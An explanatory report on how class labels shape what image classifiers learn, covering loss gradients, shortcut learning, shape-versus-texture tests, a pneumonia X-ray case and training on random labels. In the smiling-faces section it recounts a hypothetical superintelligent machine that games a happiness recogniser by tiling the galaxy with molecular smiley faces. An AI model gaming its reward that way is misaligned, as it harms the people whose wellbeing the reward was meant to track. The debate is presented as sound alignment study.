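# What class labels teach an image classifier: training targets, category boundaries and human concepts

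## How a label acts on a network during training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers collect a large set of pictures, people record a category for each one, and a training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers agree with the recorded ones. In this report, ImageNet means the 1,000-category dataset that a 2012 recognition contest drew from a larger collection of the same name. CIFAR-10 is a smaller dataset, with 60,000 photographs in ten categories.

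Someone who labels a photograph as a dog could also say whether a wolf or a toy dog counts, and what to do with a picture of a single paw. None of that goes into the training file, which holds one number per picture. How much of this understanding a network can acquire from the pictures and numbers matters because people use classifiers on pictures that nobody has labeled. On those pictures, the results can depend on whether the network learned the category its makers intended or something that only coincided with it on the training pictures.

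### Class, label, concept and boundary

A *class* is one of the fixed set of categories a classifier can output. A dataset of cats, dogs and foxes has three classes. An image's *label* is the class that the dataset records for it, whether or not it is right. If an annotator (a person who judges which class an image belongs to) marks a photograph of a beagle as "fox", the label is fox, and training uses fox as the correct answer.

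The *concept* is what the annotator understands by "dog", including how she would judge cases she has never seen, such as a hairless breed or a dingo. A *category boundary* is the division between the inputs that a person or a model puts in a class and those they leave out. A person's boundary for "dog" lies somewhere between the husky and the wolf, and is perhaps a little vague. For a network, *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) defines the boundary exactly, as the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability. The person's boundary and the network's may divide the training pictures in the same way but differ on other pictures.

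### From a word to a vector

The software replaces the word "dog" with a number before the loss function uses the label. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the standard image loader sorts the class names alphabetically and gives each one an index, so cat becomes 0, dog 1 and fox 2. With German folder names (*Fuchs*, *Hund* and *Katze*), the fox would be 0 and the cat 2. PyTorch's loss function for classification, *CrossEntropyLoss*, accepts either such an index or a list of probabilities, one for each class, as its target, but not a name.

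Integers are an awkward way to represent categories because they have sizes and an order. The chapter *Softmax Regression* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a shop that numbers its ten kinds of clothing from 1 to 10 and fits a model directly to those numbers. A prediction of 5.5 then means halfway between a coat and a sandal, and the squared error for mistaking a T-shirt (1) for an ankle boot (10) is 81 times as large as for mistaking it for trousers (2).

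The usual remedy is a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in the position of the recorded class and a 0 everywhere else. The beagle's target is (0, 1, 0). Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, √2, so the encoding puts dogs no closer to foxes than to cats. This removes the false order, but also any true resemblance between the classes that the annotator knew about. If the trained network treats foxes as dog-like, it must have learned this from the pictures.

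A target that names exactly one class is a *hard label*. A *soft label* spreads probability over several classes. Hard labels are more common, but each carries little information. A label chosen from 1,000 classes provides at most log₂ 1,000 bits, just under ten, about a photograph with many thousands of pixels.

### One training step

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, known as the outputs or logits. They can be any size and of either sign. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each output and dividing by the total:

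p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the output for class k. The *cross-entropy loss* is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label, −ln p_y. Programmers often write it as a sum over all the classes, multiplying each log-probability by the matching entry of the one-hot vector. In the University of Cambridge's *Deep learning* lecture notes this sum is "just an algebraic trick" for keeping the one term that counts.

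Suppose the network, partway through training, produces the outputs (2, 1, 0) for the sleeping beagle.

| Class | Output | Exponential | Probability | One-hot target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |
| dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 |
| fox | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The network gives cat the highest probability. The loss is −ln 0.245, about 1.41. The last column shows the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each output rises. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y. Differentiating with respect to z_k gives p_k, minus 1 if k is the recorded class. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target.

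Training moves against the gradient, so the dog output rises, the cat output falls a lot and the fox output falls slightly. If we could apply a step of size 1 directly to the outputs, those for cat, dog and fox would become (1.335, 1.755, −0.090). The probability of dog would rise from 0.245 to 0.551, and the loss would fall to about 0.60. But the program can change only the weights, and it takes much smaller steps, averaging over a batch of pictures.

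The label also affects the layers before the last one. The network's *representation* of the photograph, h, is the list of numbers it computes in the layer just before the outputs. Each class has its own weight vector w, and its output is the product of w and h plus a constant. By the chain rule, the gradient on h is 0.665 w_cat − 0.755 w_dog + 0.090 w_fox. The label affects the earlier layers only through this gradient, and the training step adjusts them to move the beagle's representation towards the dog weights and away from the cat weights.

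The program does not use the word "dog" or the other row headings in the table, which are there for the reader. It has only positions 0, 1 and 2, and the label determines which one holds the 1 in the target. If the annotator had clicked "fox", the same picture and outputs would have given a loss of 2.41 and a gradient of (0.665, 0.245, −0.910). The step would have pushed the network towards classifying the beagle as a fox, and nothing in the calculation would have shown that the label was wrong.

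### Names drop out, groupings do not

Suppose two networks train on the same photographs, but the second uses the German numbering, which swaps the labels 0 and 2. The second network starts with the same weights as the first, except that those of the first and last output units are swapped. On every picture, the two networks give the same probability to the recorded label, so they have the same loss. Their gradients are also the same, except that those for the two output units are swapped. The networks therefore still match after every training step, apart from the swap, and their inner layers stay identical.

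Similarly, *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (Mohan, 2026) shows that, in a wide family of layered functions, reordering the units of a layer leaves the overall function unchanged if the weights applied to their outputs are reordered to match.

In practice, a random number generator sets the starting weights, so nobody swaps them. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, call a learning method "label-permutation equivariant" if permuting the labels in the training data only permutes the answers of the function it learns. Adam, AdaGrad and gradient descent with momentum, all standard training methods, have this property if the starting weights of the final layer are drawn independently from a single distribution. The property holds for the distribution of functions that training can produce, so two particular runs may still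 differ by chance.

Renaming the three classes "sofa", "Tuesday" and "seven" would leave an ordinary classifier's trained network unchanged. Not every learner has this property by construction. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) concerns models that receive a whole new dataset as input after their own training is over. These models must be designed so that it makes no difference whether "red" is the first class or the second. Names also affect systems that read them as text, which is a different kind of target.

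Changing *which* pictures share a label changes what the network has to learn. Suppose the photographs are re-sorted so that class 0 holds animals indoors, class 1 animals in gardens and class 2 animals in the wild. The beagle on the sofa now has label 0. With the outputs from the table, its gradient becomes (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), so a training step on this picture raises output 0 and lowers the other two. A picture of a cat sleeping on another sofa now also raises output 0, whereas under the old labels the two pictures raised different outputs. Swapping output units cannot undo this change, because the pictures are grouped differently. The network must now retain whatever distinguishes a living room from a lawn, but the loss no longer requires it to retain what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

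So the labels hand over a partition of the training pictures, a sorting of them into unnamed heaps.

### What the loss rewards

A single step drags the outputs towards a single label. Over a whole training run similar pictures pull as well, and sometimes they pull in different directions. Suppose a dataset has both "laptop" and "notebook" among its classes, as ImageNet does, and contains a great many near-identical photographs of portable computers. Seventy per cent of them have the label "laptop" and 30 per cent "notebook". If the network gives every one of these photographs a probability p for laptop and 1 − p for notebook, its average loss on them is

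−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the average loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611. At p = 0.5 the average loss is 0.693. At p = 0.99 it is 1.389, because each "notebook" label then has a loss of 4.6.

In general, the expected loss on an image is lowest when the output for each class equals the probability that the image's recorded label is that class. To prove this, let q_k be the probability that the recorded label is class k. The expected loss of an output p is −Σ q_k ln p_k. Subtracting the expected loss of the output q leaves Σ q_k ln(q_k/p_k). Since ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, setting t = p_k/q_k and summing over the classes shows that this difference is never negative, and is zero only when p equals q for every class (Gibbs' inequality).

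The derivation doesn't use the meaning of "laptop", so the best output is 0.7 and 0.3 whatever produced the 70 per cent. The cause might be a real difference between two kinds of computer that is too subtle for the photographs to show, the habits of an image search engine, or seven annotators who always say "laptop" and three who always say "notebook".

The chance that a garment is a shirt differs from the chance that a dataset records "shirt" for its photograph, but textbooks tend to pass over this. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the result above with a blurry photograph that is 60 per cent likely to be a shirt and 40 per cent likely to be a T-shirt, and calls 0.6 and 0.4 the "true" probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, object to such language in general because they regard "the true distribution of the data" as an ill-defined idea. They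 write instead of a *reference distribution*, which in most machine learning is just the dataset. Their objection is right for labels, because only the chance of the record enters the loss.

The record comes from a *labelling procedure*, which consists of the class list, the image search that found the pictures, the question put to the annotators, and the rule for combining their answers. The training target is the behaviour of this procedure. When the procedure reproduces what annotators understand by a category, the target matches the concept. If it labels every wolf in a collar "dog", the best output for a collared wolf is dog. This is a *systematic label error*, which recurs for a recognisable kind of image, so a model can learn to reproduce it. A *random label error* does not depend on what the image shows, and it distorts the target less. If one dog label in ten changes to cat or fox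 by chance, the best output for a clear picture of a dog is 0.9 for dog, which is still the highest score.

This is an ideal result that requires, according to Panahi and colleagues, a network flexible enough to express the label probabilities and training that attains the lowest possible expected loss over the whole population of pictures. A real dataset is finite, and it usually contains each photograph once, with one hard label, for which the best output is 1. A network that can fit every label separately can therefore minimize its training loss without ever outputting 0.7. It outputs 0.7 for the near-identical computers only to the extent that it treats them alike, which depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others that fit the training data equally well.

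### Two accounts of what labels teach

On one account, labels are only targets that divide up the data. ESIEE Paris' *Representation Learning*, a course text, gives the reasoning. Nobody tells the network which properties of a picture are relevant, and training favours whatever helps to separate the classes. If a background pattern predicts the class, the network may preserve it even though it isn't part of the intended concept. For example, if every dog in the dataset lay on a sofa, the network could use the sofa to identify dogs. On this account, a classifier agrees with people because somebody chose the training pictures well.

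The rival account gives the pictures a larger role. Photographs have structure, and dogs resemble one another in many ways. Labels, together with that structure and a suitable inductive bias, might lead a model to the annotators' concept even though no label contains it. A theorem in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) gives this account some support. The theorem assumes that a few hidden factors, such as position or colour, generate each picture, that no two settings of the factors give the same picture, and that the members of each class cluster around a centre in the space of factors. Under these assumptions, a network that fully minimises the cross-entropy loss recovers the hidden factors, up to a linear transformation.

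In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in the true factors. This fell to 82.1 per cent with twenty factors, and to 65.5 per cent with five factors when the members of each class lay very close to their centre. Reizinger and colleagues also tested ImageNet-trained networks on real photographs. From the networks' representations, they could predict most of the factors marked by human annotators better than chance, though some, such as brightness, could also be predicted from the raw pixels.

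The theorem supports the rival account less than it appears to, because it assumes that the classes match clusters in the pictures. It also holds for almost any labelling that respects those clusters, even one that gives every photograph its own label. This suggests that what the network learns depends mostly on the pictures and rather little on what the labels mean. A network could also represent an animal's size, shape and colour perfectly and still put the dingo in the wrong class.

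On one account, labels only divide up the data. A network should then be able to fit a senseless division as well as a sensible one, and on new pictures it should reproduce the quirks of the labelling procedure along with its good judgements. On the other account, labels and image structure together lead the network to the concept. It should then sometimes give the label the annotators intended where they recorded the wrong one, and it should classify kinds of picture that nobody labelled as the annotators would.

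## Smiling faces: the argument that labelled examples do not fix a concept

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make very intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in "human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". They would then build the recogniser permanently into more intelligent machines, where signs of happiness would act as rewards and signs of unhappiness as punishments.

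Training the recogniser is an ordinary classification problem. People label recordings as happy or unhappy, and a program learns to reproduce the labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought the plan would fail at this step. He raised the objection in a book chapter that he circulated in draft in 2006, and argued it at length in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008). In his scenario, a machine with such a recogniser and enough power over matter might collect its rewards by filling the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The scenario is extreme, but the claim behind it also applies to a classifier of dogs and foxes. Many different concepts fit any set of labelled examples, and the examples alone do not determine which one the annotators had in mind.

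### Counting the possible divisions

Yudkowsky supports this argument by counting the possible ways to classify images. An image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept such as "smile" either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide the images into two classes.

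Labels rule out most of these divisions but do not determine whether any unlabelled image belongs to the class. With three pixels, each black or white, there are 8 possible images and 2^8 = 256 ways to divide them. Labelling five of the images leaves 2^3 = 8 divisions that agree with the labels. Four of these put any given unlabelled image in the class and four leave it out. In general, if m of N possible images have labels, 2^(N − m) divisions remain, and exactly half of them include any given unlabelled image. A learner that gave the remaining divisions equal weight would be guessing on every unlabelled image, however many labels it had.

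A useful learner therefore needs an inductive bias before it sees any labels, and *Magical Categories* concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

The count is correct, but nearly all of those divisions are patternless lists that no real network could represent. A network with 25 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has at most 2^800,000,000 different settings, so its design rules out almost all of the divisions before training starts. The labels then supply little of the information needed to choose among the rest. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and at just under ten bits each their labels carry about 13 million bits, far short of the 800 million needed to specify one setting. (Many settings compute the same function, so the real gap is smaller.) Something other than the labels must therefore determine how the network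 classifies new cases. But the count is no evidence that networks classify them differently from people, because the same argument applies to a child who learns the word "smile" from a few dozen faces.

### Why a drawn smile can pass

The smiley-face argument also needs a specific wrong rule that a network might plausibly learn. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with three pictures of smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The rules "a living person is showing pleasure" and "there is an upturned curve below two dark spots" both give the recorded label for every training picture, so they have the same loss, and no gradient pushes the network from one to the other. If the curve is easier to compute from pixels, the network will probably use it.

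A yellow smiley badge has the curve and the spots but does not show a living person. The two rules therefore classify it differently, and no picture in the training set shows which classification is right.

The obvious fix is to add drawn smiles to the training set with the label "not a smile". This deals with badges but not with dolls or wax figures, because someone has to think of each case before it can be labelled. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in May 2003, using "tiny little micromachined mannequins" instead of drawings, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his answer.

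Even someone who thought of every case would have to decide how to label them, and the right label can depend on what the classifier is for. A person sorting paintings would label the Mona Lisa as smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard would exclude a molecular smiley because he wants the machine to make people happy. *Magical Categories* calls this kind of category unnatural, meaning that its boundary depends on the values of the person who draws it. The essay's most telling example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. No number of pictures of living and dead people from Ancient Greece could teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in Ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case never affected how the pictures were labelled.

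The Schiavo example is a stronger objection than the count, because a better inductive bias would not help when the annotators themselves had not worked out where the boundary lay. This may be a large problem for happiness, though it seldom is for dogs and foxes.

### Can a machine be that clever and that stupid?

Hibbard first replied in an email of 5 June 2006, arguing that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, they could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than humans and would not mistake a tiny drawing for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

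In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky answered that distinguishing two images and classifying them are different tasks. Any program can distinguish a smiley from a face, because their pixels differ. The question is whether it puts both in the class "smile". He is right. Someone who can easily tell a beagle from a poodle still calls both of them dogs.

Hibbard gave a better reply on 15 June. He argued that people largely agree about how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner will come to agree with them too if it is rewarded for agreeing. He conceded that there would be borderline cases, but people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being. By then he had also given up on a fixed recogniser. In a design he published in 2004, the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward, so new cases would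 be labelled as they came up.

Engineers fix ordinary classifiers in much this way, by collecting the mistakes, labelling them and training again. Yudkowsky had objected in his email of 6 June that the correction would come too late if the machine was already powerful enough to produce smileys in vast numbers. That objection depends on the machine's power, so it hardly applies to a program that sorts photographs.

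Hibbard's reply works only if rewarding agreement on labelled cases also produces agreement on unlabelled ones. Intelligence makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, responded in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He argued that intelligence requires reliable, deep abstractions, so a very intelligent machine would not mistake smiling faces for happy people. It might still fill the world with smiling faces if those were its goal. If Legg is right, a capable learner would represent something like the concept of happiness, but the output trained on the labels might not use it.

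Even if Hibbard's learner succeeded, it would at best acquire the annotators' judgements of happiness, and people can be wrong about a smile. The forum post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* illustrates the problem with a learner that has to predict which objects a person will call trees. If a papier-mâché tree fools the person, they will label it "tree". The rule "looks like a tree to this person" predicts that label correctly and the rule "is a tree" does not, so training favours the rule about appearances. This is the same result as for the loss function, which rewards a network for reproducing the behaviour of the labelling procedure.

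### Natural categories

A more promising reply begins with the world instead of the learner. *Neural Categories*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, describes an imaginary factory that sorts two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are typically blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark, and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are typically red, cubic and smooth, do not glow, and contain palladium. A simple network that strengthens the connection between any two features that often occur together predicts that a furry, egg-shaped object will glow and contain vanadium, even though the network has no unit for "blegg" and nobody has labelled anything.

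Such correlations seldom arise by chance. A reader commented under the essay that two different physical processes might be producing the two kinds of object. "Is it really a blegg?" would then be a question about which process made the object.

A numerical example shows why a learner might find the category. Suppose that half the objects are bleggs and half are rubes, that 95 per cent of bleggs are blue and 95 per cent are furry, that 5 per cent of rubes are blue and 5 per cent are furry, and that colour and fur vary independently within each kind. Half of all objects are then furry, compared with 90.5 per cent of blue objects. Among bleggs, 95 per cent are furry whether or not they are blue. One yes-or-no variable, whether the object is a blegg, accounts for the entire correlation between colour and fur. A method that predicts features using few variables will tend to find this one, whatever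 its other biases. People and networks might then arrive at the same division, and a few labels would be enough to match class numbers to clusters.

This would answer the counting argument if three things were true of the class: the annotators' concept matches a cluster, the cluster shows up in the pixels, and the network learns that cluster rather than others that fit the labels. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes that classes match clusters, but the match can fail even when the clusters are real. Dolphins group with fish by outline and habitat but with mammals by their lungs and milk, and a photograph shows the outline, not the lungs or milk. The learner's design also matters. *Neural Categories* points out that even its two toy networks embody different assumptions about the structure of the world.

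Appealing to natural categories is a good reply to the argument that labelled examples do not fix a concept when the concept is "boat" or "bear". The reply is poor for "happiness" if Yudkowsky is right that the boundary of happiness depends on human values.

### What networks seem to use

Whether real networks learn human concepts is an empirical question, and Freiesleben (2023) found the evidence mixed in a review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He points out that a network could correctly label sweaters and shoes by using the shape that defines each garment, or familiar clues such as shoelaces. It could also do so by using reliable clues that people ignore, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters, or accidents of the dataset, such as the background.

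Some evidence favours the optimists. Engineers routinely take a network trained for one task and adapt it to another with little new data, which would not work if it had learned only accidental patterns in the first dataset. A method called TCAV provides further evidence. Researchers collect images that do and do not show some concept, such as the colour red, and find the direction in an inner layer that best separates the two sets. They then check whether moving an image's representation in that direction changes the classifier's output. They found that one network used colour to recognise fire engines and another associated aprons with women.

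However, adding noise too faint for people to see can change a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", which suggests that networks also rely on predictive features that are invisible to people. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He speculates that people leave many more useful features unused than they use.

He is more sceptical of the popular idea that single units in a network stand for single concepts. In his view, part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing it worsens the predictions that depend on the concept. One well-known study counted a unit as a match when the region it responded to overlapped by as little as 4 per cent with the region a person had marked. Even the best examples shown in the study overlapped by no more than 30 per cent.

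Freiesleben also argues that if networks developed the same natural categories as people, this would suggest that those categories come from solving hard prediction problems rather than from an innate human sense of which things are alike. He leaves open the possibility that many human concepts are only social conventions, in which case the pictures would contain nothing for a network to find.

### Shape against texture

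A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answers on pictures like the training ones but is not the rule people intended. Ordinary test pictures cannot reveal it, because the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on them. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The researchers had chosen its training photographs to produce this result, so the example shows that shortcuts are possible, not that they are common.

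Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks that nobody had set up to fail. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over an image, and was then the standard design for classifiers.) They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with the shape of one class and the texture of a second, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the set contains 1,280 such images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. The score, known as shape bias, is

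n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of images classified by their shape and n_texture the number classified by their texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

The people in the experiment saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They went by shape in 95.9 per cent of the answers that counted, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN trained on ImageNet. The network had learned its classes from labels that people had checked, and it agreed with people on most ordinary photographs, but its answers differed sharply from theirs when an image had the shape of one class and the texture of another.

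Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81 per cent. Every picture had kept its old label. The labels had been compatible with classifying by shape or by texture, and the network favoured one or the other depending on the pictures it was trained on.

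### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary classifiers still lean towards texture on tests of this kind. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), conventional CNNs favour texture, people overwhelmingly favour shape, and models that learn to generate images fall closer to people. The results also vary greatly between kinds of object.

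Several newer training methods increase the use of shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image networks on a modified TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and found that the standard ones relied mostly on texture. Adding guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) kept the same classes but changed how the pictures looked over the course of training, to imitate how human eyesight develops from infancy. It reports that this made the networks robust and reliant on shape.

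What the test measures is now in serious doubt, though. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed different kinds of feature in a controlled way. It concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline) and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. In the original test, an image with the "texture" of a chair also contains chair colours and bits of chair outlines. The icons may also have prompted the human participants to match outlines.

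The repainted texture also covers the background. *Visual Anagrams* describes a version of the test that removes the texture from the background and leaves the object unchanged. This change alone raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had on the original test. Some of the improvement from 22 to 81 per cent may therefore come from the network ignoring cluttered backgrounds rather than recognising shapes better.

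Kim and colleagues object to the score as well. A network that names the shape correctly on 8 per cent of the images and the texture on 2 per cent has the same shape bias as one that scores 80 and 20 per cent, although the first recognises hardly anything. The usual procedure also considers only a few of the classes that the network can output. When Kim and colleagues allowed CNNs all of their ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape on an average of 4 per cent of the images and the texture on 21 per cent. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is 0.16 with all the classes and 0.40 with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

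Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes best by shape, such as hourglasses, and the other ten best by texture, such as brain coral. Each picture shows only one of the two cues. On a scale where 1 is perfect, human agreement about the textures was 0.80, compared with 0.29 for the old images. CNNs trained on ImageNet identified 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. They can evidently use both cues, but the two figures come from different classes and do not show which cue would determine the CNNs' answer when a single object has both.

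CNNs therefore use more than texture, but they weigh visual cues differently from people who have learned the same categories. Engineers can change a network's weighting without changing any labels.

The most capable models of 2026 learn from text and images together, not only from class numbers, but they still use shortcuts that show up when cues conflict. *CueClash* (2026) tests such models on how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space, using pictures whose flat layout sometimes suggests the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 96 per cent of the time when the layout was helpful and 61 per cent when it was misleading. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 94 and 69 per cent. At least one current model can do the spatial reasoning itself, since Claude Opus 5.5 answered 95.5 per cent of the questions correctly when given the objects' coordinates as text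 instead of a picture.

### Pneumonia, or the hospital

*Magical Categories* illustrates the danger of shortcuts with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance, because the tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits he never found an original source, and the story may well be a legend.

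In a medical counterpart, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

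Researchers trained CNNs to detect pneumonia and measured how often a randomly chosen image with the disease received a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy chests from the NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, scores 0.861. The networks could follow such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each one. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their image processing and the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to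 show left and right.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the gap, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on new images from the same two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This makes it hard to attribute the gap simply to harder images in Indiana.

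This could have happened even if every label were correct. An image with a Mount Sinai marker was more likely to be labelled "pneumonia", so even a perfect learner would have used the marker. The training pictures with the drawn smile were consistent with more than one rule, and the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. With the X-rays, however, using the marker improved accuracy on the training images, so a better inductive bias would not have been enough, and the remedy was to change which images went into the training set.

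## Random and partly wrong labels: what is learned when labels carry little or no meaning

A network trained on the chest X-rays could learn the wrong rule even if every label was right. Other researchers have corrupted the labels without changing the pictures, which tests both the view that labels are only targets and the rival explanation based on the structure of the pictures. The experiments give each view some support, and the results depend largely on whether the label errors follow a pattern the network can learn.

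### Labels with no meaning at all

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random class. They drew the labels once, before training, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck" throughout, while a very similar frog was labelled "horse". They then trained several kinds of network with the same settings they used for the true labels.

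| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a CNN) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (an older CNN) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. On new pictures they did no better than guessing, which is wrong 90 per cent of the time with ten classes. Training started slowly because different pictures at first produced unrelated changes to the weights. But the labels stayed the same on every pass through the data, and once the networks began to fit them, they finished quickly. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet's roughly one million training pictures, without having its settings adjusted for the task. The networks could even fit random labels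 for pictures made of random pixels. This took less time than with photographs, perhaps because random images differ from each other more than photographs of the same kind of object do.

Fifty thousand labels from ten classes take only about 166,000 bits to store, and the small Inception has 1.65 million weights. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough, about a sixteenth of the small Inception's total.

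Those who see labels as mere targets are therefore right that a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence that a network has learned a concept, or even that there was one to learn.

The experiment does not show that networks memorise in the same way when the labels are true. After training on true labels without the usual precautions against memorising, the small Inception classified almost 86 per cent of new pictures correctly, which it could not have done by memorising answers alone. Adding two of these precautions (randomly cropping the pictures and penalising large weights) raised its accuracy only slightly, to 89 per cent.

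Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that the result rules out applying the classical guarantee that a method will reliably succeed on new data. That guarantee applies to methods that can choose from only a limited range of rules, because a rule from a limited range is unlikely to fit the training data by luck. A method that can fit a million random labels has no such limit, so the guarantee no longer applies. This does not mean that the method will fail, because the guarantee covers every possible kind of data, and photographs may happen to suit neural networks.

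Many researchers explain success on new data by arguing that training favours "simple" solutions among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual solution with such success. The explanation therefore assumes that simple solutions work well on photographs, which is what it was supposed to explain. I think this objection is fair, but an inductive bias can work well before anyone has proved why.

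### What remains of the pictures

A network trained on random labels does take something from the pictures. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a CNN called VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, and then trained it again on 25,000 different pictures. The second round often went faster than it did for a fresh network, whether its labels were real or random. The first set of labels held no information about the second, so the benefit must have come from the pictures. (Large weights can speed up training by themselves, so the researchers shrank the weights back to their original overall size between the two rounds.)

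Part of the explanation lies in the first layer, where each unit multiplies a small patch of the picture by a set of weights called a filter. Patches vary a lot in some respects, such as overall brightness, and little in others, such as fine chequered patterns. The *principal components* of the patches are these independent directions of variation, ranked by how much the patches vary along them. Maennel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training on random labels gives the filters the same principal components as the patches.

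The proof relies on symmetry and assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights favour no direction. Suppose we reflect all the inputs and starting weights along one principal component, so that a patch that was brighter on the left is now brighter on the right. Their distributions stay the same, and the random labels are independent of both. The trained weights are reflected too, so any set of trained weights must be as likely as its mirror image. If the weights along two components tended to rise together, then in the mirror image one would tend to rise as the other fell. The same distribution cannot have both tendencies, so the weights along different components must be uncorrelated. The filters and the inputs therefore share their principal components.

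Real labels break the symmetry because they depend on what the picture shows. But a patch three pixels wide contains almost no information about whether the picture shows a dog, and Maennel and colleagues also found close alignment in networks trained on real labels.

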